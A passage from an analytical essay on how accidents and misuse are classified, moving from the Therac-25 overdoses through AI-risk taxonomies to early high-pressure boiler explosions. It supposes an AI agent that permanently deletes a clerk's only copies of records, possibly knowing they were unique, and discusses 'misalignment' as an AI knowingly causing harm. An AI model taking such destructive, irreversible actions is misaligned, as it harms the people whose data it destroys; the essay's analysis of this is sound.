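After hearing about Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, discovered that the Therac-20 had the same flaw. His centre used a Therac-20 to teach students. Whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times in a week, and then the trouble disappeared for months. Borger worked out that new students were triggering the flaw by editing their entries in odd ways. The hardware then kept the beam from turning on, and nobody was hurt. In the model's terms, *u* was high and *b* was close to zero. The two machines differed in other respects too, but this is good evidence that the flaw was lethal in the Therac-25, rather than a nuisance, because that machine lacked the interlocks.

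### How the maker explained the warnings away

The Tyler accidents came after three earlier overdoses. In June 1985 a woman in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician, "You burned me", and he replied that it wasn't possible. The hospital's physicist said he asked AECL whether the machine could produce an unspread electron beam, and its engineers told him three days later that it could not. AECL claimed nobody had told it of the injury before 1986. In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped and displayed "no dose" several times in a row. The operator pressed "P" each time, until the machine would not continue. An AECL technician later estimated the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

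AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton failure either. It suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, redesigned the mechanism and announced that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000, although it admitted to the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. That figure was one reason staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, did not suspect the machine when a woman there developed striped burns in December 1985. They looked for other explanations and even X-rayed her heating pad. AECL wrote to them that the burns could not have come from "any malfunction of the Therac-25 or by any operator error", and that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere.

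In September 1985 a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended a device that would check the turntable's position independently of the computer. In November Canada's radiation regulator asked for the same device, and also wanted dose-rate faults to end the treatment, so that operators could not just press "P" to continue. AECL did not install the device. It still let operators continue after a dose-rate fault, but cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. This is hard to excuse as ignorance of a new technology, because outsiders had told AECL how to limit the damage from software flaws it did not know about.

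The sixth overdose, at Yakima on 17 January 1987, came from a different flaw. During setup, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable whenever the counter was not zero. The counter could only go up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to give the "set" command at that moment, with the turntable in a position meant only for a guiding light. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and he died in April. The operator had mistakenly left film under the patient, but that did not contribute to the overdose. His command was part of the normal procedure, so this accident looks much more like immaturity alone than those at Tyler do.

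In February 1987 the FDA and the Canadian authorities had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. The final list of corrections that July included the independent turntable check and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

Leveson and Turner warned against declaring a machine safe after fixing individual bugs, because "There is always another software bug." The sociologist Charles Perrow had gone further in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however careful the people who run them are.

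Perrow called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see. He called it tightly coupled if each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a timetable mix-up unfolds slowly and staff can improvise a solution. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Chemical plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow concluded that small failures in such systems will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, without claiming that they are frequent.

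He doubted that the usual remedies would help. Extra safety devices add parts that can interact. Complexity also requires people on the spot to be free to use their judgement, while tight coupling requires strict rules from the centre, and it is hard for an organisation to have both.

The Therac-25 fits this description well. A keystroke interfered with the magnet settings through shared computer memory, and no operator could have seen this happening. The machine also shut off the beam only after three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds and was too slow to prevent injury.

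Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, challenged Perrow's pessimism. They studied organisations that ran dangerous, complicated operations with very few serious accidents, such as US aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. They found that flight deck crews on carriers followed strict routines in ordinary work, but in a crisis authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. That suggests Perrow's dilemma is less rigid than he thought. Crews also trained constantly, checked one another's work and treated small failures as warnings. In one often-told case, a sailor received a commendation for reporting that he had lost a tool on deck, even though his report halted flying.

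AECL did almost the opposite, telling hospitals that reported burns that an overdose was impossible and that there were no other cases. Therac-25 users eventually formed their own group and compared their experiences. At a meeting in March 1987, they reviewed all six accidents with the company and the regulators, and one participant said they agreed on a course of action in a single day. An organisation that learned from small failures would probably have held that meeting in 1985.

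The Berkeley findings still offer limited reassurance about a new technology. A carrier's crew inherits decades of experience and can rehearse the same landing thousands of times, whereas nobody at Tyler could rehearse for a fault that nobody knew existed. The political scientist Scott Sagan also found so many close calls in the records of the US nuclear forces that he sided more with Perrow, since a good safety record may be partly luck. But the Therac-20 is evidence against the bleaker reading of Perrow, because the unforeseen interaction happened there repeatedly and simple hardware made it harmless. Perrow may be right that people cannot foresee every combination of failures, but they can sometimes prevent the harm without foreseeing how it would arise.

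### When "error" is a verdict after the fact

The model needs a clear line between correct use and error, and the Therac-25 shows how that line can move. On 15 April 1986, four days after the second accident at Tyler, AECL told hospitals to stop using the cursor-up key for editing, to remove its cap and to fix its contacts open with tape. From that day, correcting an entry in the way the Tyler operator had done was an error. Until then it had been an ordinary use of a feature that AECL had provided. (The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its dangers.)

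Suppose, again with invented numbers, that operators make a fast correction in one treatment out of 100, and that one in 100 of these corrections causes an overdose. The risk of an overdose is then one in 10,000 per treatment. Before the letter, all of this risk counts as *a*, the risk of correct use. After the letter, if operators carry on as before, all of it counts as *ub*, the risk from errors. Patients are in the same danger, but in an accident report the blame moves from the machine to the operator.

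Pressing "P" was standard procedure too, at Hamilton as well as at Tyler. In his summary of the investigation, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents (Abstract)*, Philip Sarin attributed the overdoses mainly to the software and the manufacturer, but wrote that they "sometimes involved operator error". He was right if he meant the mistyped "x", since the operator had intended to type something else, but there was not yet any rule against correcting it quickly or pressing "P".

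People who know how an event ended find it hard to judge how likely that ending seemed beforehand. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known historical conflict and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. He asked them how likely each outcome had been, given only what came before it. They tended to rate the ending they had heard as more likely than did people who had heard none. An investigator who already knows that a keystroke killed a patient may likewise see a warning in "Malfunction 54" that the operator could not have recognized.

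Leveson and Turner went further and argued that it is not very helpful to attribute any accident to human error, because people also design, test and maintain the machines. The distinction is still useful when we ask what the Tyler operator could have learned the day before from the manual, her training or her colleagues. She could not have learned from them to avoid a quick correction, but anyone could have told her that it was risky to treat a patient she could neither see nor hear. A working monitor would not have prevented the first burst, but it might have kept her from pressing "P".

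## How has such misuse been classified?

After AECL's letter about the cursor key, an ordinary correction counted as an error. Anyone who classifies failures has to draw a similar line, and researchers, regulators and standards bodies have drawn it in different places because they wanted to know different things. Some ask what the people involved intended, and others look for the faulty part. Safety engineers mostly ask what a maker should have expected its users to do.

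In a hypothetical case, a clerk connects an AI agent to her office's shared drive and accepts the "full access" option without knowing that it lets the agent delete files. She then asks the agent to tidy a folder. It mistakes some scanned records for duplicates and permanently deletes the only copies. The agent could not have deleted anything if she had given it narrower access. She could still have saved the records despite her mistake if the system had included a recycle bin or made the agent ask before deleting. The loss is therefore a combined failure, and a useful classification would allow for both causes.

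### Intention

The astronomer Martin Rees warned in *Our Final Century* (2003) that biotechnology would let a few people kill millions, through either terror or error. He also made a public bet, which the psychologist Steven Pinker accepted, that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020. Either cause would have won Rees the bet. The distinction matters a great deal for prevention, though, because the police can look for someone who is planning an attack but have no way to identify in advance a technician who will mislabel a sample.

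Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, used the same pair of terms to study who might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that wipes out humanity or permanently and severely worsens its condition. A dangerous tool does nothing until an agent uses it, and Torres thought researchers had studied the tools but neglected the agents. Very few people would knowingly press a button that killed everyone, including themselves, but many more could do it by accident. Torres cites a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a dangerous strain of bird flu. If professionals make such mistakes, hobbyists who handle pathogens with almost no oversight will presumably do worse.

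A doomsday cult preparing to release a pathogen might accidentally let it escape early. Although the cult is malicious, Torres would treat the disaster as an error because nobody planned it that way. The label therefore has to describe the particular event, whatever the character of the people behind it. The clerk is an easy case because she meant no harm. But "error" would apply equally to the team member who mistyped a command in the S3 outage and to the programmer who wrote the Therac-25's software, and the label doesn't indicate whether the tool was sound.

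Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which explicitly excludes accidents and incompetent use. They examine when it is right to restrict what AI systems can do or who may use them, given that restrictions also hinder honest users. Their examples of restrictions include filters that refuse certain requests and checks of new customers against lists of known scammers. The narrow definition makes sense for that purpose, because no background check would have found anything about the clerk.

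Anderljung and Hazell's definition has a drawback, though, because some restrictions stop both careless people and criminals. If the agent's maker removed its ability to delete files permanently, this would thwart a saboteur and also protect the clerk from her own mistakes. Someone who used the definition to assess that restriction would count only the sabotage it prevents, and might reject a worthwhile measure.

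*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, uses a finer division. It covers severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and groups the routes to such harm by what would help against them. In *misuse*, the user means to cause harm. In *misalignment*, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In *mistakes*, the system causes harm without knowing that it will. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. *Structural risks* come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

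"Mistakes" refers to the AI's mistakes, and a user's honest error has no area of its own. The clerk's case would be a mistake if the agent took the records for duplicates. If it had registered that they were the only copy and deleted them anyway, the case would be misalignment, at least on the paper's very broad notion of what it means for a system to know something. The clerk's own part gets no label in either case, and nobody in the office could tell which case it was by looking at the folder.

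Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas overlap and do not cover everything, and they advise developers to combine remedies in mixed cases. They largely set mistakes aside because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to make severe harm from them unlikely. Their concern is harm to humanity as a whole, so the loss of some office records falls far below their threshold. However, the clerk lacked one of the few remedies they list for AI mistakes, a "shield" that checks an action before the system carries it out.

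Allan Dafoe, one of the DeepMind researchers, had written about structural risks in 2019 with Remco Zwetsloot in *Lawfare*, an American website on law and national security. People usually divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both words direct attention to the last step before the harm, when either a person misused the system or the system misbehaved. They added *structure*, the conditions that make that step more or less likely, such as competition that pushes companies to cut corners. Perhaps the agent's maker offered "full access" because rival products needed only one click to set up.

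Some pressure of this kind contributes to almost any accident, so the structural category could easily take in cases that belong in the others. Shah and colleagues avoid this by reserving the category for harm that nobody could have prevented by changing just one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls. The clerk's loss is not structural by that test, since a single safety control would have prevented it.

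### The place of the fault

In 1989 the computer security specialists Peter Neumann and Donn Parker sorted the techniques people use to abuse computers into nine classes, among them masquerading as another user and planting "pest programs" such as viruses. The classes form a tree in which every left branch is misuse, while a right branch may still lead to acceptable use.

Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, objected that the 1989 classes are not a proper taxonomy, because one case of misuse can involve techniques from several classes. They also objected that the word "misuse" implies a deliberate act and so leaves out the many failures that begin with an accidental oversight. This second objection is fair when applied to the 1989 classes. But Neumann's 1994 list of ten sources of computer problems, which Scott and Yampolskiy reprint,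 has separate entries for inadvertent mistakes in using a system and for wilful misuse, alongside entries for flawed requirements, design, hardware and software.

Overlap between classes is also hardly a defect when a failure has several causes, and Scott and Yampolskiy's scheme allows it. They code each failure by its consequences, the human intention behind it, how hard it would have been to prevent, and the stage of the product's life at which it arose. They hoped this would help people choose a response to a failure and assess risks earlier in development. They class the intention as *accidental* if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure, *negligent* if somebody could have, *intentional* if the act was deliberate but not malicious, and *malicious* if it aimed at harm.

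They classify the Therac-25 overdoses as negligent physical harm to individuals that was preventable with some difficulty and arose in design, development and operation. A single record can thus include both a flaw in the machine and a problem in its use. They classify the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9% for 36 minutes, as both accidental and malicious, because trading programs were poorly prepared for large trades placed with bad intent.

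The codes don't show whose intention they describe. For the Therac-25, "negligent" could refer to AECL, which left out the interlocks, or to the hospital in Tyler, which treated a patient whom the operator could neither see nor hear. Scott and Yampolskiy admit that people will judge intention and preventability differently.

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, start from the simpler question of whether the product works at all. They thought scholars and policymakers worried about unethical or malicious uses of AI while taking for granted that the systems did what their sellers claimed. They selected 283 incidents in which a failure of the technology caused harm, from a public collection of more than 800, and sorted the failures into four groups. The first group consists of systems that attempt impossible tasks, such as telling from a face whether someone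 is a criminal. The second is engineering failures, which include bad design, bad implementation and missing safety features. The third is failures that appear only after deployment, when conditions change, someone attacks the system or people use it in ways its designers did not plan for. The fourth is communication failures, in which sellers exaggerate or misrepresent what a product can do.

One example of a missing safety feature is quite close to the clerk's case. Nest Labs sold a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that people could silence by waving at it. In testing, the company found that other movements could also switch the alarm off, and it recalled the detector in 2014. No sensor can recognise a wave perfectly, but Raji and colleagues fault the product for having no safeguard to stop an accidental wave from disabling it.

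Under other schemes, two more of Raji and colleagues' examples might well count as user error. In one, the Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year, which made false matches more likely. The researchers call this an unanticipated interaction and a failing of the product, because designers can prevent such use with instructions, warnings or error messages. In the other, the American Civil Liberties Union used the default setting of Amazon's facial recognition software, Rekognition, to compare members of the US Congress with police mugshots and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police ought to set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. But that advice was in manuals that users did not read, and Amazon's own promotion had used 80% or 85%. A police officer who kept the default would have been following the promotion,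 even though the manual treated this as a mistake.

Examples like these correct the habit of blaming users, but they can also lead readers to overlook the user's responsibility. An officer who runs a search knowing that the photograph is too blurred has made a choice that a warning on the screen might not have changed. Raji and colleagues kept only cases in which the technology had failed, so their collection can't be used to estimate how often a system that works properly causes harm because a user makes a mistake.

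*Not the machine's fault*, a 2025 article in *AI & Society*, attributes AI failures to people, though not only users, who have applied computation to a problem that does not suit it. This describes the search for criminal faces very well but is less helpful for the clerk's case. Whether a record matters to an office may depend on things that appear nowhere in the files, so perhaps nobody should leave that judgement to software. But computers are well suited to finding files that look alike and moving them to a separate folder, and the agent could have done that instead.

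Some researchers have derived their categories from incident reports. To link the ways AI fails to the kinds of task it performs, Zhan, Sun and Miranda (2023), in *How Does AI Fail Us?*, analysed 466 incidents from 2013 to 2023 and identified six failure modes: artifact malfunction, artifact misuse, algorithmic bias, agency oversight, situational unresponsiveness and value misalignment. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also identifies six mechanisms by which AI does harm in practice and divides them by intention. The intentional ones are harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems, and the unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight and harm from the way a system is integrated into its surroundings. Both lists have separate categories for what people do and what the machine does, so the clerk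 and the agent could each be assigned one if the record allows more than one category.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) wrote *The AI Risk Repository* to provide a common language for the risks in dozens of earlier taxonomies. Their project, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether they do so intentionally, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Risks that fit none of the main answers go under "other". The clerk's loss is clearly unintentional and comes after deployment, but neither "human", "AI" nor "other" shows that it resulted from both the agent's bad decision and the access that the clerk gave it.

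*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks along seven dimensions, and it supplies the missing answer by allowing the source of a risk to be humans, AI or a combination of the two. Another dimension, competency, records whether the AI succeeded at something people did not want or failed at something they did want. Chin suggests measures based on these classifications, such as analysing the causes when harm was unintentional. However, the clerk's manager could not tell from the label "combination" whether to retrain her or return the software.

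### Ways of using a system

People who study automation or write safety standards have mostly focused more on ordinary behaviour than on faults. In a 1997 article, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people deal with automation. *Use* is voluntarily switching it on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, and *disuse* is neglecting it, often after too many false alarms. *Abuse* happens when designers automate a function, or managers introduce the automation, without proper regard for its effect on human performance.

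Parasuraman and Riley wanted to explain why people rely on machines too much or too little, and their scheme can classify the failings of several people in one case. On the Royal Majesty, the officers' reliance on the GPS was misuse in this sense, and the cruise line's failure to train them was arguably abuse. Parasuraman and Riley pointed out that abuse can lead to misuse, so the scheme can also describe how one person's failing leads to another's. It is weaker on plain ignorance. The clerk may not have trusted the agent very much, but she did not know what she had allowed it to do.

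The medical-device standard IEC 62366, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, helps manufacturers decide which uses they have to design and test for. Under the standard, use is *normal* if it follows the instructions or, for a device without any, generally accepted practice. Normal use can include use errors, and only normal use without them is *correct use*. For example, a nurse who means to set an infusion pump to 5 millilitres an hour but enters 50 is still within normal use, so the manufacturer has to design and test for that error.

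*Abnormal use* is a conscious, intentional act or omission that goes against normal use and is beyond what the manufacturer could still reasonably control through the design of the user interface. Suppose nurses keep silencing a pump's alarm, against the instructions, because it goes off all day for no good reason. If the manufacturer could reasonably have designed a better alarm, the nurses' behaviour doesn't count as abnormal use.

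ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises writers of safety standards for all kinds of products, uses a similar category called *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. This is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", such as standing on a swivel chair. Designers should consider such use from the start. According to the guide, they should first try to remove a hazard by changing the design, then add guards, and use warnings only for the risk that remains.

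The European Union's AI Act has a similar definition, which refers to use outside a system's *intended purpose* and covers foreseeable human behaviour and foreseeable interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. In October 2026 the definition was in force, but this duty did not yet apply. An agent that tidies folders would in any case be unlikely to count as high-risk.

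The reference to purpose makes the clerk's case hard to classify, because she used a tidying agent to tidy. Under the Act, the intended purpose includes the conditions of use that the provider has specified, so the classification depends on the provider's instructions. If they tell users not to grant deletion rights, she has departed from them in a foreseeable way, but if they don't mention deletion rights, she has used the system as intended. A provider could therefore move the case from one class to the other by adding a sentence to the manual, much as AECL did with its letter. This is a good reason to make providers assess both kinds of risk, since they then gain little by relabelling one as the other.

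What people can foresee also changes with experience. Chair makers can foresee that people will stand on chairs because everybody has seen someone do it. When AI agents were new, their makers had little except imagination to guide them, and it may have seemed far-fetched that an office worker would misread a permission screen and lose the only copy of some records. After the first widely reported deletion, nobody could call it far-fetched. Whether a misuse is "foreseeable" is therefore a more useful test for technologies that people have used for decades than for those that nobody has mastered. Makers can gain some of this experience early by watching inexperienced people try a product before it goes on sale, as makers of medical devices do.

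### The clerk's case under each scheme

Some of the entries below are judgement calls, especially where a scheme has only short names for its categories. The medical-device standard applies only by analogy.

| Scheme | Where the clerk's case falls | Can one record show both causes? |
|---|---|---|
| Rees; Torres | Error | No |
| Anderljung and Hazell | Outside the scheme, because nobody intended harm | No |
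| Shah and colleagues | Mistake by the AI, or misalignment if it knew the records were unique | Partly: areas may overlap, but the user's honest error has no name |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, perhaps with structural causes | Partly: they look beyond the last step, but "accident" does not separate user from machine |
| Neumann and Parker | Outside the scheme, because there was no deliberate abuse | No |
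| Scott and Yampolskiy | Financial harm to an organisation; negligent; trivially preventable; arising in design and operation | Yes, with several codes |
| Raji and colleagues | Missing safety feature and unanticipated interaction | Yes, but both count as failings of the product |
| *Not the machine's fault* | Computation applied to an unsuitable problem | No |
| Zhan and colleagues | Artifact malfunction or artifact misuse | Only if a record may have two modes |
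| CSET | AI failure or failure of human oversight | Only if a record may have two mechanisms |
| Slattery and colleagues | Unintentional, after deployment, caused by a human or an AI | No, except as "other" |
| Chin | Unintentional failure by a combination of humans and AI | Yes, but in one word |
| Parasuraman and Riley | Abuse by designers or managers; misuse by the clerk if she trusted the agent too much | Yes |
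| IEC 62366 | Use error within normal use | Partly: a confusing screen can explain the error, but the agent's decision has no place |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | No: the term describes only the use |
| EU AI Act | Intended use or foreseeable misuse, depending on the instructions | No: the term describes only the use |

A term can reasonably describe only the use, since another part of an investigation can cover the machine. But counts can mislead when people give each incident a single label and treat it as the cause. In a hypothetical database of 100 incidents, 20 involve only a user's mistake, 20 only a technical flaw, and 60 both. Someone who records user error whenever it is present will report it in 80% of incidents, while someone who gives priority to technical flaws will report 80% technical failure from the same data.

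If the database allows two labels, each appears on 80 incidents and the percentages add up to 160. This result is more useful because perfect users would have prevented 80 of the 100 incidents, and a flawless product would also have prevented 80. A manager who sees only "80% user error" may conclude that a better product could prevent at most 20. The choice of label can vary this way in practice, as it did with the Kiro outage.

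Using more labels also requires more facts, which outsiders seldom have. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) sorts 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024 into 13 types over four stages of an AI system's life. It acknowledges that incidents involving processes known only to developers, or to the organisations that adopt AI, are missing or underrepresented because these bodies disclose so little. If a newspaper reported the clerk's case, readers would learn that an AI agent had destroyed some records, but they might never learn what the permission screen looked like. A researcher who relied on the article would then apply only one label, even if the classification allowed several.

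### Blame and remedies

Some people distrust such categories because they suspect that they are used mainly to assign blame. Amazon's quick verdict of "user error" on the Kiro outage and the hospital maintenance firm's contract to reduce such errors are some evidence for this. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* refers in its title to the search for responsible parties.

An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, argues that the usual way of finding fault does not suit AI agents. That method is to identify an actor, establish a duty and connect a breach of that duty to an injury. It works if the actors are human, they make decisions one after another and investigators can trace the causes. According to the article, AI agents break all these assumptions at once, so that a failure is "everyone's and no one's". Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic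 Accountability* is more concerned with the risk that individual users will end up with the blame. It points out that most media coverage of ChatGPT's effect on higher education dealt with cheating and misuse by students.

AIhub's description fits some failures better than others. A log would show who granted the agent access and what it deleted, which is enough to suggest at least two ways of preventing the next loss, even if nobody can explain why the agent took the records for duplicates. Blame is also sometimes appropriate. Outsiders had told AECL how to make the Therac-25 safer, and a vocabulary in which nobody is ever at fault would have served the company's interests.

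Those who defend the categories reply that different failures need different remedies. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* illustrates this with two examples from warfare. In the case of Minab, in Iran, the system correctly processed wrong data, and a person using the same database would have reached the same conclusion. In the second example, which is hypothetical, combatants unlawfully use a civilian vehicle once, and a system then classes all similar vehicles as legitimate targets, which no human analyst would do. Correcting the database would have helped at Minab, but preventing the vehicle error would require changing the system or no longer using it for such decisions.

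This reply is convincing when misuse is classified by intention. Checks on customers may stop some criminals but would not stop the clerk, while a clearer permission screen would help her but would not deter a criminal. The reply is less convincing when the classification is by whether the person or the machine was at fault, because one remedy often covers both. The interlocks of the Therac-20 kept the beam off without anyone having to decide whether the students or the programmer had caused the problem. A recycle bin would likewise have saved the records whether the clerk had picked the wrong folder or the agent had misjudged the files. The office can install one before it agrees on the cause. It will need a more exact account of the cause later, since a recycle bin can't recover a confidential record that the same agent has sent to the wrong address.

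Investigators can describe causes more freely if someone else decides who pays damages. In American transport, the NTSB looks for the probable cause of an accident, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits over damages. Its report on the Royal Majesty could therefore list several causes without saying who was liable. Most AI incidents have no such investigator, and the vendor, the customer or a reporter is usually the first to label them.

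## What did high-pressure steam show?

When a high-pressure boiler exploded in the nineteenth century, people usually blamed its owner or operator, and seldom the engineer who designed it. Leveson (1992), in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, thought this unfair and feared that the same would happen with computers. In her history, which IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021) reprinted, engineers built boilers they did not understand and sold them to people who understood them even less. Economists have since estimated the rate of steamboat explosions per passenger-mile, which allows a check on part of her account.

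### Why the pressure rose

James Watt's engines let steam into a cylinder and then condensed it, leaving a vacuum that the piston moved towards. In *Life of Richard Trevithick*, Francis Trevithick estimated that the vacuum contributed about 14 pounds of force per square inch and the steam only two or three. Friction and an imperfect vacuum cut the useful total to about 8.5 pounds. The atmosphere can't supply more than about 15 pounds per square inch, so anyone who wanted much more power from this design had to build a bigger cylinder.

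Stronger steam removed that limit. To push with a force of 850 pounds, a piston needs an area of 100 square inches at 8.5 pounds per square inch, but only 20 square inches at 42.5. In 1803 Richard Trevithick, Francis's father, was running an engine in London at 40 to 45 pounds per square inch. He said it used considerably less coal than one of Watt's. Small engines without condensers could also drive boats and locomotives.

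Watt refused to build high-pressure engines because he thought the danger of explosion unacceptable. His patent had nevertheless claimed an engine driven by steam pressure alone, though he never put it into practice. After the patent expired in 1800, Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States introduced high-pressure engines at almost the same time. At Coalbrookdale in 1802, Trevithick started a pumping engine at about 50 pounds and let the pressure rise to 145 while it ran. Local engineers said the boiler could not sustain that pressure for five minutes, but they soon left "with a solid countenance and a silent tongue".

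Leveson points out that engineers quickly learned a lot about what steam did in the cylinder but very little about what it did in the boiler. One likely reason is that they could measure how well an engine worked but not how close a boiler was to bursting. Mine owners in Cornwall compared engines by their "duty", the weight of water that a bushel of coal would lift by one foot, and a better engine soon paid for itself. In a boiler, by contrast, corrosion and overheating happened out of sight, and an explosion destroyed much of the evidence.

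### Greenwich, 1803

On 8 September 1803, builders were using one of Trevithick's engines to pump water out of the building site of a tide mill at Greenwich. The apprentice who looked after the engine had fastened down the lever of its safety valve, so that no steam could escape through it. He then went off to catch eels in the foundations and left a labourer in charge. Trevithick, who inspected the exploded boiler, wrote that a spanner held the lever down, while a local history, *Trevithick boiler explosion East Greenwich* (2024), says it was a piece of timber.

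The labourer noticed that the engine was running much too fast and stopped it, but he did not free the valve. With the engine no longer using steam, the valve shut and the fire still burning, the pressure rose until the boiler burst. Three men died at once and a fourth some days later. The explosion threw a piece of iron, weighing about a quarter of a ton, more than 125 yards. The boy had been away for an hour and was just about to release the valve.

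The historian Richard Hills, quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005), called this "the usual tale". In his brief version, a trained boy left and an untrained man made a mistake, but he leaves out that the boy had disabled the valve himself. In Reason's terms, the boy committed a violation, and the labourer made a mistake by following a rule that works for most machines, to switch off anything that runs too fast.

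The boiler was also immature. It was made of cast iron, the fire touched it directly, and any workman could tie down its valve. On the Sunday before the explosion it had become red hot and its joints had burnt, yet the builders kept using it. Trevithick had been selling boilers without knowing their safe pressure limit. Three weeks after the explosion, he asked a scientific friend, Davies Giddy, to calculate what pressure would burst a sound boiler an inch thick, and wondered whether gas might have caused the explosion.

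This was a combined failure. The steam would have escaped if the labourer had freed the valve, or if the boiler had had a second valve that neither man could reach. The burnt joints may have mattered less, since even a sound boiler will eventually burst if the steam has no way out, though it might have lasted until the boy freed the valve. Trevithick promised to fit two valves in future, to keep the fire away from cast iron, and to add a mercury gauge that would blow out and release the steam if a valve stuck. According to Today in Science History, his railway locomotive of 1804 had a safety valve or fusible plug beyond the engineman's reach.

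*The Times* also said that engineers should build valves that "common workmen cannot stop" at will, but it added that Watt's engines would not explode in this way. Watt's firm wrote to a prospective customer of Trevithick's that high-pressure steam was too risky to leave to "careless enginemen". Leveson believes that Watt's campaign and the publicity about accidents slowed the adoption of high-pressure steam in England. Trevithick, who was not a neutral witness either, told Giddy that nobody had stopped an engine because of the Greenwich explosion and that customers had ordered more than 700 horsepower.

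### Why safety devices were not enough

A common type of safety valve was a plug held in a hole by a weighted lever. Steam lifts the plug when the steam pressure times the area of the hole exceeds the force from the lever. If the hole measures 4 square inches and the lever multiplies the force of a 40-pound weight by ten, the valve opens at 100 pounds per square inch. Adding 20 pounds to the weight raises that to 150. In 1830 the steamboat captain and engineer T.J. Haldeman wrote that scarcely one engineer in twenty could do this calculation (Bernhardt, 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*).

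The valve mattered most when the engine stopped. An early treatise, *The steam engine*, compared the steam stored in a boiler with the amount the engine used in one stroke. If the boiler holds enough steam for *S* strokes, and the fire keeps making steam at the same rate after the engine stops and the valve fails, the steam becomes *k* times as dense in the time of

(*k* − 1)*S* strokes.

A common low-pressure boiler held about ten strokes' worth of steam, so the steam's density would triple in the time of 20 strokes. In a boiler that held only one stroke's worth, it would triple in the time of two. At 26 strokes a minute, the speed of Trevithick's London engine, the first would take 46 seconds and the second less than five.

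Engineers fitted boilers with fusible plugs, pieces of metal with a low melting point that were supposed to melt and let the steam out if the boiler overheated. Yet the number of explosions continued to rise. Leveson gives two reasons: engineers did not understand how boilers generated steam, and they misjudged the people and conditions that their safety devices would have to cope with.

American river steamboats illustrate the first reason. The water in their boilers stood only about an inch above the flues, the iron pipes that carried hot gases through it. The pumps that supplied water ran off the engine, so they stopped when the boat stopped at a landing, while the fire kept burning. As the water fell, the bare iron overheated and weakened. The boiler could then burst at a pressure its safety valve allowed. Fusible plugs addressed this danger in principle, but chemists were still trying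 to make a reliable alloy in the 1850s.

In 1830 the explosion of the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis prompted the US Treasury to pay for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. The physicist Alexander Dallas Bache led the work from 1831 to 1836, and his team blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the common belief that water in a hot boiler could break down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. It also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden jump in pressure. Injecting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure, and injecting more lowered it further, contrary to another popular theory that the water would flash into steam and burst the boiler.

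These results were slow to reach people working on the rivers. According to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), the institute published its report in its own journal and in only 500 separate copies. It circulated more widely in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

Boiler operators often had little training, and some engineers had served apprenticeships of only three months. Passengers enjoyed races and urged captains on. Bernhardt quotes an account of a captain who jumped onto the safety valve as another boat overtook him and swore he would "beat her, or else blow up". Engineers also had a safety reason to override the valve, because a boat without enough power in a strong current could hit rocks or another vessel. Such collisions drowned many more people than explosions killed.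 A valve that limited the pressure therefore protected passengers from explosions but exposed them to collisions, which its designers don't seem to have considered.

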